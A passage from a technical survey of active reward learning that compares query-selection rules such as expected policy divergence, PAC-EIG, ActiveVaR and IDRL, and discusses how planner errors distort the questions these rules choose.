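Suppose the predicted reward of a state is $|m|$ below the best rating, with a standard deviation of $s$. The expected improvement is $s\,\varphi(m/s)-|m|\,\Phi(-|m|/s)$, as before. Here $m$ and $s$ describe the reward of one state, whereas in the value of information they describe the difference in return between two policies. The two rules would agree if choosing a policy meant choosing one state and staying there.

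In the food example, the robot starts with the same prediction and uncertainty for all four items, so expected improvement ranks the cherry and the pear as highly as the apple and the corn. If the robot had reason to think the pear was delicious, it would ask about the pear first, even though the pear is out of reach.

Lindner and colleagues designed an environment called Junction to show what can go wrong. The agent passes through 15 states with no reward and reaches a fork. The upper and lower paths have five states each, and the agent moves forwards or backwards along them at random, whatever action it takes, so the only decision that matters is which path to take at the fork.

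| Path | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Lower | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The upper path contains the best state, but the agent cannot stay there, so the lower path is better. Once the expert has rated the best state at 0.91, expected improvement favors states that might have a higher reward. Suppose the system predicts a reward of 0.5 for the second state of the upper path, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true reward would have to be more than four standard deviations above the prediction to beat 0.91, so the state's expected improvement is practically zero, even though low rewards like this one are the reason to avoid the upper path.

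The system may still choose the right policy, because its choice depends on the predicted reward of every state. Its Gaussian process also assumes that neighbouring states have similar rewards, so a rating at one end of a path gives some information about the rest. But expected improvement does not select queries by how much they would help identify the best policy. It also needs numerical ratings, because it measures improvement over the best reward so far, and a comparison does not provide a reward value.

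### Looking for a change in the policy

In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) tried expected improvement and several similar rules on robots that learn from numerical ratings. They noticed that such rules can lead the robot to ask about behaviour it has already abandoned. Their own rule, expected policy divergence, scores a question by how much the answer would change the policy.

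The robot learns in rounds. It makes a batch of attempts, gives each one a weight that rises with its predicted reward, and fits the next policy to the weighted attempts. Before asking for a rating of one attempt $o$, it imagines the rating $R$, updates the reward model, and calculates the next policy $\pi^*$. It compares this with $\tilde\pi$, the next policy without the rating:

$$\mathrm{EPD}(o)=\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\int\pi^*(\omega)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(\omega)}{\tilde\pi(\omega)}\,d\omega\right]$$

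Here $\omega$ stands for the settings of the robot's controller. The integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The robot asks for the rating only if the score reaches a threshold.

Averaging over all possible ratings would take too long, so the researchers tried only two ratings, one standard deviation above and below the prediction. They left out a rating equal to the prediction because it wouldn't change the expected rewards. The robot can also calculate the divergence from the weights on its attempts, without fitting either policy. If a rating would shift the weights on two attempts from 50–50 to 90–10, the divergence is 0.37.

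Expected policy divergence ignores how much return is at stake, as does a rule based only on which policy is best. If the planner works perfectly, changing the policy can't lower the expected return under the updated beliefs, but it may barely raise it. Expected policy divergence scores two answers equally if they would change the policy equally, even if one would raise expected return by 0.4 and the other by 0.004.

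The problem is more obvious in Lindner and colleagues' version for small environments. They used deterministic policies, for which the Kullback–Leibler divergence is not well defined, so they counted the states in which the two policies differ. In Junction, a correction at the fork decides the whole return but changes the action in only one state.

### How policy divergence did in its first tests

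Daniel and colleagues compared their rule, expected policy divergence, with probability of improvement, which selects for rating the attempt most likely to beat the best one so far. They chose probability of improvement for the comparison because it had needed the fewest ratings of the four standard rules they tried. The test was a simulated reaching task in which a five-jointed arm had 100 parameters to learn. With thresholds that gave the two rules similar final performance, expected policy divergence needed fewer ratings. Under that rule, the learner stopped requesting ratings once the policy had settled, after about 400 attempts, whereas under probability of improvement it continued to request them.

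The rival rule also relied on two restrictions. It could select questions only about the latest batch of attempts, and it had to stop for the round if its top choice already had a rating. Removing these restrictions almost doubled the number of questions it used but hardly changed the number for expected policy divergence.

In a simulated task where a robot had to swing a pendulum upright, expected policy divergence needed less than half as many ratings and did slightly better. A real robot then learned the swing in all three trials, with about eight ratings per trial. In the same paper, a robot hand learned to grasp a box after 6, 12 and 27 ratings, but those trials used probability of improvement. The researchers gave all the human ratings themselves.

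These experiments support choosing questions by their expected effect on the policy instead of searching for the highest reward. They don't show that expected policy divergence is better than information gain, because the researchers did not test information gain. Later comparisons may also understate how well the rule can perform. Daniel and colleagues found that imagining only an optimistic rating led to more questions than imagining both a high and a low one, but Lindner and colleagues used only the optimistic one. Their version also runs the planner in full for every possible question, while the original calculates a single policy update, so testing it in their larger environments would have taken too much computation.

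### Looking for disagreement between policies

A system can also look for disagreement among the policies it already considers plausible, without predicting how each answer would change them. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) does this without learning a reward function. The method assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind. The expert sees two short clips that start from the same state and picks the one that looks more like what the target policy would do. The system uses the answers to build a posterior distribution over policies.

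Their first rule, query by disagreement, draws a starting state and two policies from the posterior. It runs both policies for $K$ steps and adds up the differences between their states and actions:

$$g=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{K}\lVert s_t-s'_t\rVert+\lVert a_t-a'_t\rVert\right]$$

If $g$ exceeds a threshold, the system shows the two clips to the expert. Otherwise it draws another state and another pair of policies. The threshold makes the clips easy to tell apart. If one of the two policies were exactly the expert's target and did not act randomly, the expert would pick its clip at least 95% of the time.

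The second rule, expected belief change, starts with a larger set of candidate comparisons. For each one, it calculates how far either answer would shift the posterior over policies and averages the two shifts, weighted by the probability of each answer. It then picks the comparison with the highest average. This resembles information gain, but the uncertainty is about the policy instead of the reward. The rule therefore avoids needless questions about reward functions that lead to the same behaviour.

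Neither rule distinguishes differences that matter from those that don't. A robot that passes a table on the left and one that passes it on the right produce very different clips, even if both routes suit the person equally well. Without a reward function, the system cannot learn that the routes are equally good, so it treats either one as a mistake if the target policy takes the other. IDRL avoids this by measuring how much two policies differ in return.

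Wilson and colleagues compared both rules with a baseline of random questions on four standard control problems, using a simulated expert whose target policy was close to optimal.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Mountain Car (drive an underpowered car up a hill) | More than 500 random questions needed to match 50 chosen by expected belief change |
| Cart Pole (balance a pole on a moving cart) | Both rules learned much faster than random questions |
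| Acrobot (swing a two-link robot into a handstand) | Little difference; random questions needed only 25 |
| Bicycle (keep a bicycle upright) | Little difference |

Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement in every task except Bicycle, but took about ten times as long to compute. In Mountain Car and Cart Pole, many policies behave almost identically, so with random questions the expert often had to compare two clips that were hard to tell apart. In Bicycle, the tests began near a balanced position, where bad policies are easy to spot and good ones are not rare.

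In the Mountain Car experiment, the random baseline differed from the other two rules in more than one way. It compared policies drawn from the prior, ignoring all the expert's earlier answers, while the other two rules drew theirs from the posterior. Part of the tenfold reduction may therefore come from comparing policies that were still plausible, rather than from measuring disagreement or belief change. A baseline that compared random pairs of policies from the posterior would have separated the two effects.

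## Aiming at the learner's own mistakes, or at rewards that imply the same behaviour

IDRL, maximum regret and policy disagreement all choose questions by comparing possible policies. A system can instead ask for help wherever its current policy may be wrong. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) develops a rule of this kind, PAC-EIG, for systems that learn from demonstrations.

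Such systems use inverse reinforcement learning, in which an expert acts and the system infers a reward function that explains the actions. Here, a query is a starting state. The system places the expert in that state, for instance in a driving simulator, and the expert demonstrates either a single action or a whole trajectory.

To interpret the answer, the system needs the optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The highest of these values is the optimal value of the state, $V^*(s)$. The system assumes that the expert picks each action with probability

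$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

Researchers call an expert who follows this formula Boltzmann-rational. The formula extends the Bradley-Terry model from two options to several, and $\beta$ describes how reliable the expert is. At $\beta=0$ the expert acts at random. At $\beta=2$ the expert picks the better of two actions 88% of the time if their values differ by 1.

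### How earlier rules choose the wrong state

*Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) introduced the first rule for choosing such queries. The system samples reward functions from the posterior and calculates how likely each action is in a given state under each function. It sorts these probabilities into intervals, computes the entropy of the resulting distribution, and queries the state with the highest entropy. In a 15 × 15 grid where only the goal's position was unknown, the rule needed about a third as many demonstrated actions as random choice. In a 10 × 10 grid where every cell had its own independent reward, it had no clear advantage, because an action in one cell revealed little about the others.

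The rule can also query a state where the best action is already certain. Suppose that in one state the first action is certainly better, by 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. At $\beta=2$ the expert takes it 73% or 88% of the time, so the entropy is 1 bit. In another state there are two actions, each worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. It is uncertain which of these is better, but the entropy is only 0.86 bits, so the system queries the first state, where no answer could improve its policy. Bajgar and colleagues give a similar example with advantages of 4 and 6. Their example doesn't show the problem with the ten intervals used in their own experiments, because both probabilities exceed 99.9% and fall into the same interval. The problem still occurs with smaller advantages.

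In 2023, Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed the first rule for requesting whole trajectories from an expert. It starts the expert where the actions along the way are hardest to predict, and it can fail completely. Bajgar and colleagues tested it in a 6 × 6 grid with a "jail" in one corner, which the agent can never leave. All five actions have the same effect in the jail, so a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses them equally often. The entropy of the expert's actions there is therefore as high as possible, and no demonstration can lower it. The system started the expert in the jail every time and learned nothing useful. Information gain avoids this failure because a demonstration in the jail reveals nothing about the reward and so scores zero.

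*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) came closer to targeting the learner's own mistakes. Its rule, ActiveVaR, calculates the regret of the current policy from each starting state under every sampled reward function. For each state, it takes a high percentile of these regrets, such as the 95th, which is called the value at risk in finance. It then queries the state with the largest value, and the system can stop once that value falls below a safety threshold. Like IDRL, the rule ignores rewards that the agent will collect whatever it does. In one test grid, it stopped querying states from which every route crossed the same type of cell.

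In 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced regret faster than the rule of Lopes and colleagues. Cui and Niekum's method, from *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, chooses trajectories by information gain about the reward and shows them to a person, who marks the good and bad segments. This method produced better policies than ActiveVaR for the same number of critiques. But it took 866 seconds to choose each query, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR, because it repeats the Bayesian inference for possible labels.

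ActiveVaR can, however, query a state because of a mistake that happens later. Suppose both actions in state A lead to state B, one with a reward of 2 and the other with a reward of −2. In B, one action earns 10, the other −10, and the task ends. The possible rewards are known, but not which action earns which. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst regret is 20 from B and 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from A, so ActiveVaR queries A. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, its expected regret is 10.5. Learning the correct action in A would lower this only to 9.5, while learning the correct action in B would lower it to 1. The problem arises only when the expert demonstrates a single action, since a full trajectory from A would also show what to do in B.

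### Immediate regret in three classes

PAC-EIG separates the mistakes by measuring what the agent loses through its next action alone. If the current policy $\pi^A$ takes action $\pi^A(s)$ in state $s$, its immediate regret there is

$$R(s)=V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\pi^A(s))$$

Both terms assume optimal behaviour after the first action, so a possible mistake in B no longer counts against A. The immediate regret is 0 or 4 in A and 0 or 20 in B.

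Information about this number alone would not be enough. Bajgar and colleagues describe a state with a safe action that returns 0 and two others that return 50 and −100, in an unknown order. A cautious policy takes the safe action, and its regret is certainly 50. There is nothing left to learn about the size of the regret, although an expert could show the agent how to gain 50. The method therefore records a separate regret relative to each alternative action:

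$$R(s,a)=\max\{0,\;Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,\pi^A(s))\}$$

The two risky actions now have regrets of 50 and 0, or 0 and 50, and a demonstration can settle which.

The goal is a policy that is "probably approximately correct", or PAC: under the posterior, its regret must be at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. PAC-EIG sorts each immediate regret into one of three classes:

$$E_{s,a}=\begin{cases}\text{correct} & \text{if } R(s,a)=0\\ \text{approximately correct} & \text{if } 0<R(s,a)<\epsilon(1-\gamma)\\ \text{not correct} & \text{if } R(s,a)\ge\epsilon(1-\gamma)\end{cases}$$

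The factor $1-\gamma$ accounts for mistakes that add up. A policy that loses $x$ at every step loses $x+\gamma x+\gamma^2x+\dots=x/(1-\gamma)$ in total. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the loss allowed at each step is less than 0.01.

The system queries the starting state $s_0$ whose demonstration $\tau$ has the highest mutual information with all these classes together:

$$\max_{s_0}\;I(\tau;E\mid s_0,\mathcal{D})$$

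While still learning, the system uses a provisional policy that takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state, even if another action has a higher expected return. Bajgar and colleagues also define Reward-EIG, which replaces the classes $E$ with the reward function. This is ordinary information gain applied to demonstrations, and they recommend it when the goal is to learn the reward itself, as in research on what motivates mice in a maze.

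The classes reflect little of how much return is at stake. Bajgar and colleagues write that PAC-EIG would query B in the earlier example if $\epsilon$ were large enough for a loss of 4 to be acceptable. But the system would still be unsure whether its action in A is "correct" or "approximately correct", and resolving this adds as much to the score as resolving whether its action in B is "correct" or "not correct". With a reliable expert, the two queries therefore score almost equally. Merging "correct" and "approximately correct" would fix this, but the convergence proof needs the "approximately correct" class.

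### The convergence guarantee

The proof shows that the system always has something to learn until it reaches the PAC standard. If no policy meets the standard, there must be a state where the provisional action is "not correct" with probability at least $\delta/|\mathcal{S}|$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. In the same state, that action is optimal with probability at least $1/|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, because the policy picks the action most likely to be optimal. The expert would act differently in these two cases, so one demonstrated action provides at least this much information, in nats:

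$$I_{\min}=\frac{\delta\left(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)^2}{4\,|\mathcal{A}|^2(|\mathcal{A}|-1)^3\,|\mathcal{S}|}$$

Across all possible provisional policies, the uncertainty about the classes is at most $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)\ln 3$. Dividing this by $I_{\min}$ gives an upper limit on the expected number of queries.

That limit is far too high to be of practical use. For a 10 × 10 grid with five actions, $\beta=4$, $\delta=0.1$ and a permitted loss of 0.01 per step, it is about nine trillion queries. Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that it is tight. It is still useful because it rules out endless queries about an uninformative state such as the jail.

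The guarantee holds only for finite sets of states and actions. It also requires a known model of how actions change the state and a Boltzmann-rational expert with a known $\beta$. The PAC standard is defined using the system's own posterior, so a poor prior or a wrong value of $\beta$ could make a bad policy look safe.

Bajgar and colleagues call this the first such guarantee for an imperfect expert, but an earlier result covered noisy answers too. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the true reward function was on a finite list $\mathcal{H}$. They proved that their method picks the right entry with probability above $1-\delta$ after

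$$t\ge\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

queries, where $\lambda$ depends on the noise and on how informative the available queries are. The proof needs a strong link between states: it must be possible to get from any state to any other through a chain in which at most one entry on the list changes its recommended action at each link. This condition fails if the list is rich enough to make every policy optimal for some entry. PAC-EIG needs no such condition, and it accepts a nearly optimal policy where the older method looks for the exact one.

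### PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG in gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues used simulated experts in all their experiments and ran each experiment with 16 random seeds. In the grid with the jail, PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG both found an optimal policy within 10 queries in every run.

In an 8 × 8 grid with a random reward in each cell, the agent could start anywhere. PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG performed about equally well at reducing both regret and uncertainty about the reward. ActiveVaR roughly matched them, and the other rules did worse. When the agent may start in any cell, it needs a good action everywhere, so learning the reward and learning the policy require much the same information.

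The results differed in a 10 × 10 grid with only two starting cells. The best method was a version of PAC-EIG that multiplies each state's immediate regret by the expected discounted number of visits to that state, taken from the current policy's visitation vector. By the 50th query, this version had reached zero regret and met the PAC standard with $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$. Plain PAC-EIG did no better than Reward-EIG or ActiveVaR, so the improvement came from ignoring mistakes in states the agent seldom visits rather than from measuring mistakes instead of rewards. IDRL applies a similar weighting through its visitation vectors.

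*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study, compared how much information about the reward whole trajectories and single actions provide. A trajectory gave more information than one action but less than the same number of actions from separately chosen states. Which to request therefore depends on the expert's time. A driver can easily drive for a minute but would find labelling dozens of unrelated snapshots tiresome.

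All of these rules need optimal action values for many sampled reward functions. In the 10 × 10 grid, sampling took about five minutes per query. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this feasible for larger tasks by training a neural network to output a distribution over optimal action values directly. The rewards then follow from the Bellman equation without planning:

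$$r(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, the system chose among 100 starting states and the expert demonstrated 10 steps at a time. Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR both did much better than random queries, averaged over 10 runs. The experiment did not include PAC-EIG, so the evidence that PAC-EIG can beat Reward-EIG still comes from one type of gridworld.

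### Asking until the plausible rewards agree

Ellis and colleagues avoid the need for action values altogether. Their generalized acquisition function looks for a question that will make the remaining plausible reward functions agree with one another. The designer first chooses an alignment metric $f(R_w,R_{w'})$, a number that is higher the more similar two reward functions are in the respects that matter. Ideally, the system would maximize agreement with the true reward function. As it doesn't know that function, it treats each draw from the posterior as the truth in turn, and picks the query $q$ after which two draws will agree most on average:

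$$\max_q\;\mathbb{E}_{y}\;\mathbb{E}_{w,w'\sim P(\cdot\mid\mathcal{D},q,y)}\big[f(R_w,R_{w'})\big]$$

Calculating this directly would require a new posterior sample for every possible answer to every possible query. Bayes' rule offers a shortcut. The probability of each weight vector after the answer is its present probability times $P(y\mid q,w)$, divided by the overall probability of the answer. Substituting this for both draws gives

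$$\max_q\;\sum_y\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(y\mid q,w)\,P(y\mid q,w')\,f(R_w,R_{w'})\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w''}\big[P(y\mid q,w'')\big]}$$

where all the averages are over the current posterior. One sample of weight vectors is then enough to score every query.

Suppose the food-collecting robot knows that the person prefers either apples or corn, and either likes or dislikes pears. The four combinations are equally likely, and the person answers without mistakes. A question about apples and corn provides one bit of information about the reward, and so does a question about pears. Let $f$ be 1 if two reward functions favour the same route and 0 if they don't. After the question about apples and corn, all remaining reward functions favour the same route, so the question scores 1. After the question about pears, two reward functions drawn at random from those remaining favour different routes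 half the time, so the question scores 0.5.

### Three metrics, and information gain as a special case

Ellis and colleagues tried three metrics. The log-likelihood metric takes a set of reference comparisons, finds the option that one reward function favours in each, and adds up the log probabilities that the other reward function gives to those choices. It then repeats this with the two reward functions swapped.

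The EPIC metric is the negative of a distance that Gleave and colleagues developed to compare reward functions. It first converts both functions to a standard form, which removes differences that never affect the best policy, such as potential shaping.

The third metric, $\rho$-projection, represents a reward function by the probability that a Boltzmann-rational person would choose each trajectory from a reference set:

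$$\rho(R)_i=\frac{e^{R(\xi_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(\xi_j)}}$$

The metric is the negative distance between two such lists of probabilities. Doubling all the rewards changes the list, even though the best policy stays the same. If two trajectories have rewards of 1 and 0, doubling the rewards changes their probabilities from 73% and 27% to 88% and 12%. The system may therefore use some questions to learn the scale of the rewards.

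Ordinary information gain is a special case of the formula. To show this, Ellis and colleagues set $f$ to $\log P(w\mid\mathcal{D},q,y)$, the log posterior probability of the first weight vector after the answer. The second weight vector $w'$ then appears only in $P(y\mid q,w')$, and its average cancels the denominator. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w,y}\big[\log P(w\mid\mathcal{D},q,y)\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[H(w\mid\mathcal{D},q,y)\big]$$

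Maximizing this minimizes the expected entropy of the reward weights after the answer, which is what the information-gain rule does. This equivalence is only algebraic, though, because this $f$ ignores the second reward function and so does not measure agreement.

Ellis and colleagues also point out that asking one question at a time achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement if the average agreement never falls as answers arrive and each further answer adds less. They do not prove that any of their three metrics has these properties.

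### Learning in one domain and using the reward in another

In each of the three experiments, the system asked questions in one domain and had to learn a reward function for another. The simulated users' answers fitted their reward function about 95% of the time.

| Task | Questions about | Reward needed for | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 15 normally distributed features | The same features, but 10 of them always close to −1 or 1 | 50 | Log-likelihood and $\rho$-projection beat information gain on both metrics |
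| Feeding a patient | A simulated Sawyer robot arm | A simulated Jaco robot arm | 100 | All three versions beat information gain on all three metrics |
| Judging comments | Reddit's forum for veterinary questions | Reddit's philosophy forum | 50 | Log-likelihood and $\rho$-projection beat information gain on both metrics |

In the feeding task, the system had to learn where to place the spoon, and the reward was the negative distance from that position. The language task used real comments, but simulated users judged them instead of people. Each simulated user had random weights for 11 measures of a comment, including readability, sentiment and relevance to the original post.

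Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85% over information gain. In the synthetic task, each version did best on the metric it was designed to maximize. In the language task, the log-likelihood version eventually beat the $\rho$-projection version even on the $\rho$-projection metric. Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be because the method chooses questions one at a time.

The new rule has an advantage in this comparison because its reference comparisons and trajectories are meant to represent the domain where the system will use the reward, while information gain uses no information about that domain. Some of the improvement may come from this extra information rather than from measuring agreement. Testing a rule that maximized information about answers in the new domain would have helped separate the two effects. The experiments also measured only how well the reward functions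 matched. They did not train policies or include IDRL or maximum regret.

### What the system saves and what it gives up

The main practical benefit is that the system does not have to plan for every sampled reward function. It only computes the rewards of trajectories it already has, which takes very little time, whereas IDRL needed about 40 hours in the corridor experiments. Ellis and colleagues object to maximum regret because it too requires planning for every sample, to find the best trajectory for each weight vector.

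The reference set also lets the designer prepare for changes. In the flight-buying example, a reference set with some overnight flights would give the program a reason to ask whether Alice dislikes them, even if the best flight on offer today leaves at noon.

In return, the system may have to learn much more than it needs to choose one policy. Suppose the food-collecting robot has ten reference comparisons, one between an apple and an ear of corn and nine that depend on the pear. Let $f$ be the share of these comparisons on which two reward functions agree. The question about pears scores 0.95 and the question about apples and corn scores 0.55, so the robot asks about pears first. This is sensible if the robot will soon work where it can reach pears, but wastes a question if it will stay in the original grid.

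If a person compares 20 unrelated trajectories without making mistakes, 19 comparisons are enough to find the best one, but ranking them all can take 62 or more. The gap is smaller when the trajectories share a few features, because each answer also helps to rank the other trajectories.

A designer could avoid the extra questions by choosing a metric that depends only on the best policy. For example, $f$ could be the negative regret of following the best policy for $w'$ when the true weights are $w$. The rule would then minimize the expected regret of a system that acts by Thompson sampling, but a planner would again have to find the best policy for every sampled reward function.

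## When the planner does not find the best policy

Few planners can find the best policy for every reward function. An optimiser may stop at a path that no small change would improve, even though a very different path would be better, and reinforcement learning may run out of training time. A parameter-entropy rule that chooses among ready-made clips needs the planner only at the end. IDRL and the maximum-regret rule use the planner before they ask anything, so its errors can also affect which questions they ask.

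The person's answers are still valid evidence about the reward despite these errors. If the planner returns two poor paths and the person compares them, the system updates the posterior using the features of those same paths, although another question might have been more useful. In contrast, PAC-EIG and similar methods that learn from demonstrations interpret each demonstrated action through the optimal action values, so an error in those values distorts the posterior.

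### Failed policies in the candidate set

Suppose IDRL draws two reward functions in the food example, one that favours the apple route and one that favours the corn route. The planner finds the best policy for the first, but for the second it returns a policy that stands still. The difference in return between these two candidates is the reward of the cherry plus the reward of the apple. Rating the cherry is therefore as informative about the difference as rating the apple, and rating the corn gives no information about it. If the planner had found the corn route, IDRL would have had no reason to ask about the cherry.

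If another draw adds the corn route, the difference in return has a variance of 2 for all three pairs, two of which include the idle policy. The robot then asks at most one unnecessary question before it has rated both the apple and the corn. It wastes more questions if the routes share more items. With three shared items instead of one, the variance is 4 between either route and the idle policy, but still 2 between the two routes. The first step of IDRL selects the pair with the largest variance, so it tends to select pairs that include a failed policy that behaves unlike any good one.

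It also matters whether the planner fails at random or always in the same way. If it fails at random on 30% of its runs, a policy with a 10% chance of being best appears among five draws 30% of the time instead of 41%. More draws would make up for this. But if the planner gets stuck in the same place whenever that policy is best, the policy will never appear, however many draws the system makes.

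Wang and Chen (2018) proved in *Thompson Sampling for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* that Thompson sampling can fail in this way on bandit problems. They studied a learner whose optimiser may return any option whose sampled value is at least a fixed share of the highest sampled value. Their optimiser checks three options in a fixed order and returns the first that qualifies.

To see how this fails, suppose the required share is 80%, all values lie between 0 and 1, and three options have true values of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75. The optimiser checks the worst option first and the best one last. Once the learner has accurate estimates of the two worse options, the middle one always qualifies, because 0.85 is more than 80% of any possible value. The optimiser therefore never returns the best option. It often returns the worst one, and the learner never detects that this option is worth less than 80%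 of the best.

Wang and Chen designed this optimiser to fail. Kong and colleagues (2021), in *The Hardness Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Greedy Oracle*, proved that Thompson sampling can still learn with a common greedy optimiser, which builds a solution by adding the piece that looks best at each step. Its total loss, measured against what such an optimiser can achieve, grows only with the logarithm of time. Perrault (2023), in *When Combinatorial Thompson Sampling meets Approximation Regret*, gave a more general condition on the optimiser that also ensures slow growth. These results concern learners that collect reward while they learn, so they do not apply directly to IDRL, but they suggest that the kind of error an optimiser makes can matter more than the average size of its errors.

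Rules that plan again for every possible answer have a related problem. The seabed robot of Jamieson and colleagues plans by generating 50 random routes. If it generates a new set for each imagined label, it may find a better route by luck and give the picture a high score even though the label made no difference. Using the same routes before and after the imagined label, and keeping the old route among them, would prevent this.

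### A regret below zero

The maximum-regret rule can reveal a planner error. In the delivery robot example, the routes are A (10 minutes, no risk), B (4 minutes, risk 3) and C (7 minutes, risk 1). B is the best route when the weight $r$ on risk is below 1.5. The system samples two users, with $r=1$ and $r=1.4$. The planner correctly returns B for the first user but mistakenly returns C for the second.

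| Route | Cost if r = 1 | Cost if r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| B, returned for r = 1 | 7 | 8.2 |
| C, returned for r = 1.4 | 8 | 8.4 |

The regret of taking C when $r=1$, measured as a difference in cost, is 8 − 7 = 1. The regret of taking B when $r=1.4$ is 8.2 − 8.4 = −0.2. True regret cannot be negative, because no route is better than the best one. The planner must therefore have made a mistake. Measuring regret as a ratio also reveals the mistake, since 8.2/8.4 is about 0.98 and the ratio should never fall below 1.

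However, the rule adds the two regrets, which hides the negative one. The total here is 0.8, but the correct total is zero because both users want route B. The robot may therefore ask the user to compare B and C, which does not help tell the two users apart if both answer with the same accuracy. A larger planning error can raise the score. If the planner had returned A for $r=1.4$, the regrets would be 3 and −1.8, with a total of 1.2. A program should check the sign of each regret before adding them.

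The repair is to evaluate every stored policy under every sampled reward function, and to give each reward function the stored policy with the highest return:

$$\pi_j\leftarrow\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_c}\;\langle\mathbf{f}^{\pi},\mathbf{r}_j\rangle$$

In the example, this replaces C with B for $r=1.4$. Both regrets become zero, and the needless question disappears. With 200 policies and 200 reward functions, the check requires 40,000 vector products but no further planning.

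After the repair, no regret within the list can be negative, but this doesn't prove that the policies are optimal. If the planner had returned C for both users, the list would contain nothing better and both regrets would be zero from the start. The check can find an error only if the list contains a better policy than the one the planner returned, so it works best with a long and varied list.

IDRL gives no such warning, because the variance of a difference in return is never negative. The system can still use the same check to discard the idle policy if the apple route beats standing still under the second sampled reward function. This removes the false disagreement but doesn't restore the corn route.

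### Errors in the difference in return

Even with perfect policies, the system can misjudge how they differ. Lindner and colleagues estimate visitation vectors by running each policy and recording the states it visits. In an environment with chance events, two sets of runs of the same policy give slightly different estimates. Let $\mathbf{e}$ be the error in the estimated difference $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ between two visitation vectors, with a mean of zero and covariance $C$. The variance that the first step computes is then, on average,

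$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\mathbf{v}}^{\top}\Sigma\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}]=\mathbf{v}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{v}+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma C)$$

The last term is never negative, so noise makes policies look more different than they are. Suppose two identical policies each have an even chance of visiting each of 50 states once, the rewards of these states are independent with variance 1, and the system runs each policy 10 times. Each state adds 0.05 to the computed variance, for a total of 2.5, which is more than the variance of 2 for the real choice between the apple and corn routes. With 100 runs per policy, the false variance falls to 0.25. Lindner and colleagues assume that running policies takes few resources, so this error is usually easy to reduce.

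More runs do not help if the simulator is wrong. If it shows a gap where the real wall is solid, the robot may ask about a pear that it cannot reach and finally choose a route that it cannot follow. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) reports experiments in which planning with a flawed model of the environment failed catastrophically, even when the reward function was perfect. The proposed remedy, which improved performance considerably, is to train the reward function so that the rewards along a simulated run match those along a parallel run in the real environment. But a reward function that compensates for one model's flaws may be wrong for another model, so it is less useful as a record of what the person wants.

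### Ways of limiting the damage

The simplest solution is to use an exact planner where the task allows it. In their gridworlds and other small environments, Lindner and colleagues used linear programming or a table of every deterministic policy. For the navigation task with 18 marked areas, Wilde and colleagues used a planner that searches a grid of possible robot positions and movements and always finds the best path on that grid.

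The driving simulator has continuous actions, so both groups used versions of L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that improves a solution step by step. Wilde and colleagues found that it can return suboptimal paths, so they replaced its path whenever one from their precomputed list scored higher. Lindner and colleagues did the same to reduce the noise in their solver. Their planner also chose just five steering and acceleration commands and held each for 10 time steps, so even a perfect optimiser would find only the best plan of that coarse form.

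Although Wilde and colleagues assumed a planner that always finds the best path in their slider study, they chose their questions from 200 paths computed in advance. Finding the best path on such a list is easy, but the list may lack a good path that the planner missed when the researchers built it. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) also uses a precomputed pool, which can contain solutions to an easier version of the problem. The system needs no solver while it asks questions, but it needs one afterwards to produce the final solution.

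Precomputing good policies is harder for simulated robots. In the corridor experiments, Lindner and colleagues used a random search over simple linear policies. For the four-legged robot, they supplied policies for walking in four directions, so the search only had to combine them. Their neural-network version saves time by continuing to train the old candidates in parallel with the main policy, but a candidate that has learned a bad behavior may keep it under the next reward function. A quarter of the comparisons do not depend on trained candidates, because the system receives them before policy training begins.

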